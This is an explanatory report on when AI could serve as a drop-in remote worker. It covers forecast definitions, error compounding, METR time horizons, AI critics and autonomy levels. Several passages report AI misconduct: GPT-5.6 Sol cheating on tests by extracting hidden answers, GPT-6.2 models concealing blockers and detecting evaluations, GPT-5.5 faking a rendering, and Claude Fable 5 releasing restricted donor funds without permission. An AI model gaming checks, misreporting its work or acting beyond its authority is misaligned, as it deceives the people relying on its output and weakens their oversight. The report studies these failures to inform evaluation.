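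Manifold's *Will we develop Leopold's 'drop-in remote AI workers' by end of 2027?* leaves these decisions to a judge. It resolves YES if an organization has created something roughly equivalent to Aschenbrenner's description, even if only its own staff use it. If Aschenbrenner says whether this happened, the market resolves according to his answer. Otherwise, the market's creator decides. The market probability was 61% in December 2024. A trader who put the chance at about 60% said they would drop to about 50% if the creator alone judged, because Aschenbrenner has a modest incentive to confirm his own prediction.

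Metaculus appears to have no AGI question with comparable wording. The closest in wording is *What percent of U.S. remote workers will delegate complex (>1hr independent tasks)* (2024), which concerns people who hand such tasks to AI at least three times a week in 2030. The final estimate was 84% of remote workers, but those people would still have their jobs. Another Metaculus question, *What % of current workers will be replaced by AI systems* (2024), is closer to the drop-in idea because it concerns AI that does work from end to end, though it covers all workers, not only remote ones. In July 2025, its median forecast for 2030 was 14%. Each question drew only about 20 forecasters, so the figures are rough, but they are consistent with a future in which most remote workers use AI for substantial tasks and far fewer people lose their jobs to it.

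### Beating the best professionals in every office job

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much stricter milestone. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each. The benchmark is human performance in 2025, and the system must cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labor.

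This definition is strict mainly because of the word "every". An AI could beat nearly all bookkeepers, programmers and lawyers and still fall short because it was only average at, say, negotiating contracts. The institute is more lenient than dreev about price, however. An AI slightly better than a good bookkeeper at four times the price could count toward the milestone, although few small companies would hire it. The definition doesn't mention supervision. It also doesn't set a success rate, but an AI that often failed would be unlikely to outperform excellent professionals.

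The institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

These dates leave out the one-in-five chance that the panel never agrees this century. If that chance is included, the experts' figures imply about a 40% chance by 2050 (80% of 50%) and a 50% chance only in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate answers.

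Asking what a panel of experts will think in the future gives a question a clear way to resolve, but it can confuse readers. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to correct its report on an earlier survey because it had misdescribed a question framed this way. Forecasting what experts will say about AI is also not quite the same as forecasting what AI will do. If the experts are slow to agree, the question could resolve some years after AI gains the capability.

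### Why the dates differ

The table sets the requirements beside the forecasts.

| Question | Success required | How long the AI works | Human help | Cost | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Test scores, a "reliable" Turing test and one game | A conversation, an exam and a game | Not mentioned | Ignored | September 2027 (made October 2026) |
| Metaculus, general AI | One conversation, one model car, 90% on two sets of short problems | Two hours of talk, plus the car | Car assembly must be autonomous | Ignored | April 2030 (made December 2026) |
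| Barnett's Turing test | One test | Two hours | No cheating | Ignored | May 2029 (made October 2025) |
| Manifold, remote worker | Enough for employers to prefer the AI | As long as the job needs | No stated limit | Weighed together with speed | No date, but see the related market below |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Better than 90th-percentile professionals on 90% of tasks in every office occupation | As long as the tasks need | Not mentioned | At most five times human labor | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters, if before 2100 (made spring 2026) |

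The stricter definitions mostly have later forecast dates, but forecasts for a single definition also change a great deal over time. The median for Metaculus's "general AI" question was September 2032 in March 2026 and February 2033 in June, with the middle half of the probability in June between March 2029 and June 2041. By early December the median was April 2030, almost three years earlier than in June. That shift is about as large as the gap between the "weak" and "general" questions in October. The institute's survey closed in May, so it doesn't reflect whatever led Metaculus's forecasters to change their estimates.

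Different groups also give different dates for nearly the same test. Manifold's *AGI When?* refers traders to Barnett's criteria or to the Kurzweil wager, and in May 2026 its expected year was 2046, seventeen years later than the Metaculus median. Part of that gap arises because Manifold reports an average, which a small chance of a very late date can raise considerably. The rest presumably comes from differences in who is forecasting and what they gain by being right.

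A 2023 dialogue, *AI Timelines*, comes closest to holding the definition fixed. Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, who had each spent hundreds of hours on the subject, estimated when AI would be able to automate 99% of then fully remote jobs. Their medians were 4, 13 and 40 years. Although they had agreed on the milestone, they disagreed about empirical questions, including whether the absence of AI assistants that shop and book meetings was evidence of slow progress. Erdil's view has since changed. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, published in April 2025, Erdil expected remote work to be fully automated in about 20 years.

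Prices also differ widely between markets built on the drop-in remote worker, though they date from different times. In December 2024, traders on Manifold gave Aschenbrenner's version, for which internal use is enough, a 61% chance by the end of 2027. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?* stood at 15% in May 2026. It can resolve YES only if dreev's remote-worker market has already done so, and it also requires an AI that learns quickly and from experience. Consistent traders would therefore have to give dreev's version at least 15%. The strictest version, Manifold's *Will AI automate all remote jobs*, has a deadline of January 1, 2027, and stood at 6% in 2025. It requires companies to have actually replaced the workers in every remote job that the law doesn't reserve for a human, and to need no people for any part of those jobs.

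### Forecasting the spirit of the question

Comparing criteria so closely may be pointless if forecasters don't follow them. Somebody asked about "general AI" may instead give a date for a machine that can do most people's jobs. There is some evidence that this happens. One Manifold trader wrote, "I always ignore the Turing Test part of the resolution criteria", and explained that what mattered was whether AI could supplant humans. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* depends on whether its creator will be comfortable calling the system that resolves the Metaculus question AGI. Its seven traders gave a 76% chance that the question is too weak. Readers of forecasts can make the same substitution. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) includes Metaculus on a chart of when AI will fully automate most cognitive work, although neither of Metaculus's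 two main AGI questions is about that.

Forecasters have a reason to read the question's text, because their forecasts are scored against it, but the incentive is weak when the answer may be years away and the reward is play money or a better score. The 2030 median probably mixes forecasts from people predicting when a robot will build a model Ferrari with forecasts from people imagining the end of office work, and nobody can separate them afterwards. The median is therefore poor evidence about when a company could hire an AI bookkeeper.

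Vague criteria are worse, though, as *Will we get AGI before 2026?* shows. Its creator defined AGI as a system that can understand, learn and apply its intelligence to a wide variety of problems, then deleted the account. That left more than 300 traders with nobody to say what "learn quickly" meant, and they couldn't agree on which replacement definition would be stricter. Dreev thought the drop-in remote worker was harder to achieve than the most demanding Turing test. Another trader thought it was too weak, because an AI could replace a programmer on one codebase without learning from experience. In November 2025 a moderator made dreev's market the baseline for the whole series and put off the details until that market resolves YES.

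A drawback of precise criteria is that a system can fail them while meeting their purpose. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* tested OpenAI's Operator, an agent that controls a computer, on *Montezuma's Revenge*. It concluded that Operator struggled with the exact challenge but satisfied the criterion's original intention. That conclusion was possible only because the criterion was exact enough to check. Likewise, a reader who thinks robotics is irrelevant to AGI can see that Metaculus requires it and expect a remote worker sooner.

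Forecasters could write a precise question about real jobs. Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score by Dec 31, 2026?* already relies on published results from a test of paid remote projects. A question about the bookkeeper might require one AI to keep the accounts of 100 small companies for a year. Auditors would have to find serious errors no more often than at similar companies with human bookkeepers, and the owners could spend no more time on instructions and corrections than owners of those companies do. Running that trial would cost more than collecting exam scores.

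## Reliability and self-correction over long tasks

A bookkeeper has to get thousands of small things right over a year. Over that many steps, even a rare kind of mistake is likely to happen at least once. Whether an AI can do the work unattended depends on how often it makes mistakes and how many of them it catches before anyone relies on the result.

### How small errors add up

Suppose the monthly close takes n steps, such as matching a payment to an invoice or recording an unpaid bill. At each step the AI has a chance e of making a mistake, and it later finds and repairs a share d of its mistakes. It misses the remaining share, 1 − d, so the chance that a step leaves a lasting error is e(1 − d). The chance that the step ends up right is 1 − e(1 − d). If the steps are independent and a single lasting error spoils the accounts, the chance of a clean close is that number multiplied by itself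 n times:

success = (1 − e(1 − d))^n

The table assumes a mistake at 1% of steps and 200 steps a month.

| Share of mistakes repaired | Chance of a clean month (200 steps) | Chance of a clean year (2,400 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | Practically zero |
| 90% | 82% | 9% |
| 99% | 98% | 79% |

An AI that gets 99% of its steps right but never corrects its mistakes would produce error-free accounts in about one month out of seven. Halving the rate of mistakes helps exactly as much as halving the share that go uncorrected, because the formula multiplies the two rates. To get 99% of months right, the AI can leave no more than one uncorrected mistake in about 20,000 steps. It could do that by making mistakes in 1% of steps and correcting 99.5% of its mistakes, or by making mistakes in 0.1% of steps and correcting 95% of them.

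The formula overstates failure in some ways, because many mistakes do no harm and real mistakes tend to cluster. An AI that gets 1% of its 200 monthly steps wrong makes two mistakes a month on average. If the mistakes occur independently, most months contain at least one. But if they come in batches of ten, as when the AI misunderstands a rule and applies it to ten entries, the same average leaves about four months in five clean, although the bad months are much worse.

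The calculation is also too generous because it assumes that checking never introduces errors. An AI that rereads its own entries will sometimes change a correct one to a wrong one. If it catches 99% of its mistakes but also spoils one correct entry in a thousand, the chance of a month without errors falls from 98% to about 80%.

According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated mathematical results on October 6, 2026, and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It revised fourteen others the same day.

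### METR's time horizons

Counting the steps in real work is difficult because people divide the same work into different numbers of steps. METR avoids this problem by measuring a task by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method. METR hires professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents attempt each task six times. METR then fits an S-shaped curve relating an agent's chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve passes 50% or 80%.

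METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 12-hour horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also doesn't add up the lengths of separable pieces of work, so it would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Much of a bookkeeper's month is also a short task repeated, such as matching 200 payments, so an AI with a long time horizon might still match a few incorrectly.

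METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 estimated the best public models at about 12 hours for 50% success and 1.5 hours for 80%, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The uncertainty ranges were wide, at 5 to 61 hours for the first estimate and 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes for the second. METR judged that the companies' unreleased models were probably at 16 hours or more for 50% success and 3 to 4 hours for 80%.

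These figures describe models from February and March 2026, and models have improved since. In November METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also concluded that the abilities are getting harder to measure. METR had already warned that its earlier tasks could not support reliable estimates above 16 hours. One reason is that few people have done the long ones under test conditions. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and uses estimates for the rest. Statistical methods also matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the curve-fitting cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

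Cheating is a more serious problem when using the results to judge unattended work. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had run in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon depended so heavily on how METR counted runs with cheating that the measurement was hard to interpret. METR's May report had found similar problems more widely. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that automatic scoring had passed.

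An employer would find this worse than an honest failure, because the work looks finished. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 advises people to supervise the model during long coding jobs. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* objects that the selling point of such agents is that they don't need supervision, and that people who can't read code probably won't notice a problem until it has caused damage.

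### From 50% to 99%

No company would keep a bookkeeper who got half the accounts wrong, so a 50% success rate is too low for a drop-in remote worker. Estimating the time horizon at a higher success rate from the 50% horizon requires knowing how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest possible answer, which is that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. Forethought's edition of the paper gives one rationale, that a task is a series of steps and any of them can end the attempt. The idea is the error formula again, with minutes in place of steps. Success then declines like the radioactivity of a decaying element, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. If T is the half-life and t the length of the task,

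success = (1/2)^(t/T)

Solving for t gives a horizon of T × log₂(1/p) at any success rate p, where T is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is 0.32T, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145T. An AI that succeeds half the time at 16-hour tasks would succeed 80% of the time at tasks of about 5 hours, and 99% of the time only at tasks of about 14 minutes. It would make, on average, one fatal error for every 23 hours of human work.

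METR's measurements don't fit Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate. For the best public AI models in early 2026, it predicts an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours, but METR measured 1.5 hours. Across the AI models that Metavert lists, the 50% horizon is roughly four to ten times as long as the 80% horizon, while Ord's model predicts a ratio of about three.

Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a more flexible formula from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live or machines last. It adds a number k, which describes how the failure rate changes along the way:

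success = (1/2)^((t/T)^k)

If k is 1, the failure rate is constant and the formula matches Ord's. If k is above 1, failure becomes more likely as the task goes on, as with a part that wears out. If k is below 1, failure becomes less likely as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model. Ord accepted the correction in February 2026 and put the typical value for AI agents at about 0.6 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The table compares the two formulas for an AI with a 16-hour horizon at 50%.

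| Success rate | Task length with a constant failure rate | Task length with a falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53 hours | 118 hours |
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 42 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |

When the failure rate falls over the course of a task, the AI does better on very long tasks than Ord first thought and worse on short ones. The lower reliability on short tasks is a problem for employers, who mostly want short tasks done right nearly every time.

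Hamilton takes the falling failure rate as a sign that agents overcome problems as they go, but it could also arise because agents can reliably do some tasks and not others. In METR's data on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An AI that could always do exactly half of all tasks, whatever their length, and never the other half would have a 50% success rate at every task length. A curve fitted to its results would show a failure rate that drops to nothing after the first moments, even though the AI had never corrected a mistake.

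Consistent failures are easier to manage than random ones. If an AI bookkeeper always gets foreign-currency invoices wrong, the owner can give those to a person and leave the rest to the AI. If it gets a random 5% of all invoices wrong, someone has to check every invoice.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found another departure from a constant rate. Tasks of 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of 2 minutes, although under Ord's original model they should carry fifteen times the risk. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily, so progress from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

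Nobody knows which curve is right near 99% reliability. Hamilton's formula and METR's own formula fit about equally well overall, and each fits better for seven models, but Ord notes that Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long. He calls these horizons "deeply uncertain" and adds that much useful work needs 99% reliability. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Even if an AI passed 300 tasks in a row, there would still be a one-in-twenty chance that its true failure rate was 1% or higher. Faulty tasks would also limit the measurement, since a perfect AI would score only 99% if one task in a hundred were faulty.

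The formulas also give strange results at high success rates. If k is 0.37, Hamilton's estimate for METR's human testers, a person with a 16-hour horizon would reach 99% only on tasks lasting less than a second. People are more reliable than that at familiar work, so the 50 seconds in the table shouldn't be taken literally either.

If progress continues, the choice of curve affects forecasts less than one might expect. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the 50% horizon has doubled every four months, and METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at about the same pace. At that pace, a 99% horizon of 14 minutes would reach a 40-hour working week after between seven and eight doublings, or about two and a half years. A 99% horizon of 50 seconds would need between eleven and twelve doublings, or nearly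 four years. With the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues first reported, the two periods would be more than four years and almost seven years.

### Lower scores on companies' own work

These estimates come from tasks that METR chose partly because a computer can score them. AI companies have begun to measure how agents do on work their own staff give them, and the success rates are much lower. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. METR's spring figures, which were for older models, were 50% at 12 hours and 80% at 1.5 hours. A curve through those figures would predict about 72% for the shorter OpenAI tasks and 61% for the longer ones.

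*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of how long a task AI can complete with 80% success. An extrapolation from METR's chart put the best models at 26.7 hours on September 1. That was 133 times Naam's central estimate for work inside OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google, which implies task lengths of about 12 and 9 minutes. If these estimates are right, agents are 80% reliable only on very short tasks.

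Naam is probably right that benchmark horizons exaggerate what agents can do in an ordinary job. METR itself has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and much worse when a person judges the whole result. But the comparison is harsh on agents because, as Naam discusses, some tasks that researchers hand over may be impossible for anyone, either because the data don't exist or because the idea doesn't work. If a quarter of the tasks were impossible, no agent could reach an 80% success rate at any task length. The companies' results are also hard to compare over time. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% in March, but the mix of tasks changed, so part of the gain may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

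The success rates OpenAI reports, like METR's, fall more slowly as tasks get longer than a constant failure rate would predict. At a constant rate, doubling a task's length would square the success rate, taking it from 46% to 21%, but it fell only to 35%. On the Remote Labor Index, a test of paid freelance projects, success did not fall with length. Length seems to be a rough guide to difficulty in programming and a poor one across remote work in general.

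### What standard human employees meet

Most definitions of a drop-in worker imply that it should be as reliable as a person, but a person's reliability depends on the circumstances. METR's human testers are skilled, with about five years of experience on average, but they start each task without prior context. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers and warns that an AI with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what a professional who knows the job does in eight hours. The testers also fail quite often, and METR calculates a task's length only from those who finish it, so an AI that succeeds half the time at 12-hour tasks isn't necessarily half as reliable as a person.

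Hamilton compared models directly with human testers. After METR added new results in early 2026, GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had about the same overall failure rate as the people, but the people's rate still fell faster as tasks went on. A person who understood a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely failed later. Hamilton saw no sign that larger models were catching up in this respect, but the data are limited, and easy tasks could explain some of the pattern in both people and models.

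In the study by Kwa and colleagues, some people also failed because they gave up or ran out of time, while the models, which had no time limit, failed only by submitting a wrong answer. This difference can matter a great deal to an employer even when two workers have the same success rate. If a bookkeeper says on the 28th that the accounts won't be ready, the business owner can find help or ask the bank for another week. If the bookkeeper instead delivers finished statements with a wrong figure in them, the owner may not learn of the error until the tax authority finds it.

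An employee's reliability also depends heavily on other people. If a bookkeeper forgets a bill, the supplier complains. If she mistypes a payment, the ledger won't match the bank statement. If she makes a mistake at 1% of steps and catches 90% of them herself, and these outside checks catch 90% of the rest, she has a 98% chance of finishing a 200-step month with no uncaught mistakes. Without the outside checks, her chance would be 82%. A fair comparison would give the AI the same checks, and a drop-in worker would inherit most of them by taking over her job. But they might catch fewer of its mistakes, because companies designed them for human errors. A manager who skims expense claims for typing errors and odd amounts may not spot a neatly formatted claim that the AI has filled in with a guess.

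Even an AI that matched human error rates could repeat one mistake across many companies, a risk that individual employees don't create. If a popular model misunderstood a new tax rule, it could make the same mistake at every company that uses it, while a bookkeeper with the same misunderstanding would affect only a handful of clients.

Epoch AI has tested models against the standard it expects of its own staff. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met that standard on real tasks from the organization's work. The standard covers much more than avoiding mistakes, but it has the advantage that the judges know what a good employee would have produced.

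### Whether AI notices its own mistakes

Self-correction requires an AI to doubt its own work, and agents seem to do this poorly without help. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that runs the Remote Labor Index with the company Scale AI, reported results for three new models. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes agents as overly optimistic about their output and says they rarely examine it critically.

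The testers therefore added a second agent as a critic, which opened the files, took screenshots and checked the work against the client's instructions as a demanding client would. The worker then revised the project until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Claude Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety found that this improved the results but does not say by how much.

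A separate critic may help for the same reason that writers ask someone else to proofread. The worker has already judged its approach sensible, and everything it has written so far supports that judgment. The critic starts from the instructions and the finished file, and its job is to find problems.

Even with the critic, the best agent matched the professional on only 15.8% of projects. In some of the others, the critic presumably approved work that a client would have rejected. In the rest, it may have found faults that the worker couldn't fix. In the error formula, d covers both finding and repairing errors, and an AI can be good at only one of them. A model might detect that a ring in a 3D drawing looks amateurish and still be unable to draw a better one.

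In that situation, a good employee would at least tell the client. OpenAI tested whether its models do so when something blocks their work, such as a missing file. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models left such obstacles unmentioned more often than GPT-6 Astra did. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the models, covers this under "Blocker Deception". On most other alignment tests, the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra.

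Leaving out a known obstacle is different from missing an error. If the March bank statement is missing and the AI bookkeeper fills the gap with an estimate without saying so, the estimate may be quite good, but the accountant reviewing the books has no reason to ask the bank for the statement. The omission weakens human review where the accounts most need it. These models left out known obstacles despite being better than their predecessor at professional work, which undercuts the common assumption that more capable models are more trustworthy.

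OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduced how often the models failed to report obstacles. This suggests the models can report obstacles but often don't, which is easier to fix than an inability to report them. It is less clear how well the fix works outside tests. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, so it may behave better in tests than at work.

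### Critics with the same blind spots

If one critic helps, a company might hope to add several more and do without people. Errors would fall quickly as long as the critics fail independently. If a worker catches 90% of its mistakes and a critic catches 90% of the rest, 1% of mistakes get through. A second critic of the same quality would cut that to 0.1%.

But AI critics often run on the same model as the worker, or on one trained on similar data, so they tend to miss the same mistakes. Suppose 5% of the bookkeeper's mistakes come from a wrong belief about how to treat deposits, and every critic shares that belief. The critics will approve those entries, so the company can't catch more than 95% of the mistakes, however many critics it adds. At one mistake per hundred steps, the chance of a month with no uncaught mistakes can't rise above about 90%.

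The Center for AI Safety ran into this problem when it tried to replace its human judges with an automated one. The automated judge was an agent that opened the AI's work and the professional's work in real software and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The team adjusted it until its overall acceptance rate for four older models matched the human judges' rate of about 3%, then tried it on two newer models.

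| Model | Work accepted by people | Work accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge overstated success by a factor of 2.9 for GPT-5.5 and 2.3 for Opus 4.8. An employer who accepted everything the judge approved would have found at least 65% of the work from GPT-5.5 and at least 55% of the work from Opus 4.8 unacceptable, even if the judge had passed every piece of work that people accepted.

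In one project, an architecture client asked GPT-5.5 for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude, untextured 3D model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that was not based on that 3D model. A judge can discover this only by opening the 3D file and inspecting the geometry. Current agents are weak at operating that kind of software, which is also what led GPT-5.5 to fake the picture. Because newer models produce more polished work, a judge that mostly sees how the work looks will overrate them more than it overrated older ones.

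The judge still put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90 against human verdicts, so a developer could use it to tell whether a new version is better than the old one. But an owner can't use a ranking to check whether this month's accounts are right before sending them to the bank.

AI models can also struggle to judge work when no special software is involved. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to score philosophical arguments in its November tests, and they did worse than people. METR also asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models that can't reliably recognize good work of this kind will have trouble correcting their own.

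A company can reduce shared blind spots by using AI critics from different developers, giving them documents the worker never saw, or asking them to redo a calculation without seeing the first answer. A human reviewer helps partly because people make different mistakes from models. The reviewer doesn't have to be better than the AI at bookkeeping, as long as each can usually spot the errors the other misses.

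### Where tests and proofs can replace a reviewer

A mechanical check does not rely on the worker's beliefs about deposits. It can replace a human reviewer if the worker can pass it only by doing the work correctly.

Mathematics comes closest to this. A mathematician or an AI can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small, well-tested program then checks every step. If the program catches all invalid steps, d is 100% and the length of the proof no longer matters. The AI can make thousands of mistakes, because the checker rejects each one and the AI tries again. A complete formal check would have caught the sign error that invalidated three of OpenAI's manuscripts. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, but that takes far less work than reading the whole proof.

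Models are also easier to train on work that is easy to check, because developers can let a model attempt a problem many times and reward the attempts that pass. This is harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm. Newsroom America names easy checking as a reason for AI's rapid gains in coding and mathematics. AI is therefore likely to improve fastest in the kinds of work where it needs the least human review.

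Software tests offer weaker protection than proofs because they cover only the cases someone thought to include. An agent that can see the tests may write code that passes them and does nothing else. In one of METR's tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. An employer relying on tests would have to prevent the agent from accessing them or the machine that runs them.

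Accounting has had mechanical checks for centuries. Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction as both a debit and a credit, and the totals must agree. This catches an entry made on only one side. Comparing the ledger with the bank statement catches a missing or duplicated payment. Neither check catches a payment recorded for the right amount in the wrong account. Muse Spark 1.1 compared two ledgers that agreed with each other and missed the law firm's $23,500 of misfiled fees.

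Partial checks still help a lot. Suppose they cover 80% of mistakes and catch all of those, and the AI finds 90% of the rest itself. Only 2% of mistakes then remain, and the chance of a clean month rises from 82% to 96%. An accountant could skip the arithmetic and spend the time on entries that need judgment, such as whether a repair counts as an expense or an investment, or which month a cost belongs to.

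Other mistakes cannot be found by checking the company's records alone. When Claude Fable 5 released the $15,000 that a donor had restricted, its entry could have balanced and matched the bank statement whether or not the donor had agreed, because the records did not contain the donor's permission or refusal.

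## Independence: supervision, onboarding and learning on the job

A bookkeeper would have had to ask whether the donor had agreed. Remote workers often ask questions. A new bookkeeper gets a briefing and a list of suppliers, emails the owner about strange invoices, and has someone look over her first few closes. None of this makes the owner think she can't do the job. A definition of AGI that compares AI with remote employees therefore has to allow the AI some help, and when AI meets the definition depends on how much help it allows.

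### The human-contractor standard

The strictest standard allows no help once the AI has the job and the logins, so any later question, correction or rescue counts as a failure. A more realistic standard allows the help that a human contractor gets for the same work, including a briefing, answers to reasonable questions and the usual review. A contractor is a fairer comparison than an employee of ten years because a contractor, like the AI, starts without knowing the company.

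The gap between the two standards is large. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had needed at least one human intervention in more than half of their successful attempts at research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That figure covered the previous six months. In October, agents completed 35% of such tasks unaided. If the share of successes needing help had stayed the same, they would have completed over 70% with help allowed. This estimate is rough, because the share may have fallen and the two measurements may not match exactly.

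Some of that help goes beyond what a contractor gets. Any bookkeeper might ask the owner which of two suppliers an invoice refers to, but if the owner rewrites the depreciation schedule, she is doing the bookkeeper's job. To apply the human-contractor standard, an evaluator would have to record what help people gave the AI and how long it took, then record the same for human contractors on the same jobs. OpenAI's figures don't include this comparison.

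An AI that needs a little help can still replace people. Suppose a company runs an AI bookkeeper for each of 1,000 clients, and each AI asks five questions a month that take a person five minutes apiece to answer. Answering them all takes about 417 hours a month, less than three people's full-time work. Because they ask these questions, the AIs would fail the strict standard every month, even if they did everything else that 1,000 human bookkeepers used to do.

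### Two scales of autonomy

Engineers graded machines by independence long before AI agents existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment, and the car industry has a well-known scale for automated driving. For AI, *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes scales based on the tasks an agent can do, on the agent's role and on the user's role.

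The best-known scale based on the agent's role comes from Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), which rates performance and autonomy separately. It measures performance against skilled adults, with "Competent" at the 50th percentile, "Expert" at the 90th and "Virtuoso" at the 99th. Autonomy runs from level 0, where a person does everything, to level 5, where the AI is fully autonomous. Morris and colleagues expect better performance to make higher levels of autonomy possible, but people may still prefer a lower level for some tasks, including for safety.

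*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases its scale on what the user does. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, which makes autonomy a design choice, separate from ability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak one can have high autonomy if its task is simple enough.

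| Level | Role of the AI (Morris and colleagues) | Role of the user (Feng and colleagues) | AI bookkeeping at Feng and colleagues' level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool, automating small parts of a task | Operator, directing the work | The owner closes the books, and the AI suggests an account for each entry |
| 2 | Consultant, doing substantial work when asked | Collaborator, sharing the planning and the work | The AI matches payments while the owner handles unpaid bills |
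| 3 | Collaborator, working with a person as an equal | Consultant, giving advice and preferences | The AI leads the close and asks how the owner wants to treat unusual items |
| 4 | Expert, leading the work with human guidance | Approver, removing obstacles and signing off on risky steps | The AI asks only for a missing password or permission to release a donor's money |
| 5 | Agent, fully autonomous | Observer, watching with only an off switch | The AI closes the books, and the owner can read its logs but can't give it instructions |

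On the scale by Morris and colleagues, the "consultant" is an AI working on a project that a person runs, whereas Feng and colleagues use the word for the user when the AI runs the project.

On the Google DeepMind scale, a drop-in remote worker belongs at level 4 if it takes guidance from a manager, and closer to level 5 if it takes over the job entirely, as some of Aschenbrenner's wording implies. Morris and colleagues expect level 4 to become likely once general AI performs at the 90th percentile. Employers set a lower standard for people, since many average bookkeepers work with only occasional guidance.

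On Feng and colleagues' scale, a new remote worker starts at about level 3 and moves to level 4 as the owner learns to trust her. No normal employee works at level 5, where the user cannot answer a question or change the plan, and an agent that meets an obstacle keeps trying or finds a way around it. At that level, an AI bookkeeper without the donor's permission would have to decide on its own what to do with the money. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) sets its top level even higher, at an AI that can do all tasks "without oversight or control". A drop-in worker doesn't need that much autonomy, and a company would probably not want one that had it.

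Feng and colleagues also allow the user to be another AI. An AI bookkeeper could therefore be at level 4 with an AI as its approver and no person checking either. The scale measures how much an agent depends on whoever gave it the work, so an employer estimating how much staff time the agent will take has to ask who fills the user's role.

Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" to find an agent's level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate is below a chosen threshold, a standby user gives approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent reaches the threshold. The evaluators log this help and use the log to assign the level. An evaluator could test human contractors the same way to see whether the AI needs more help than they do.

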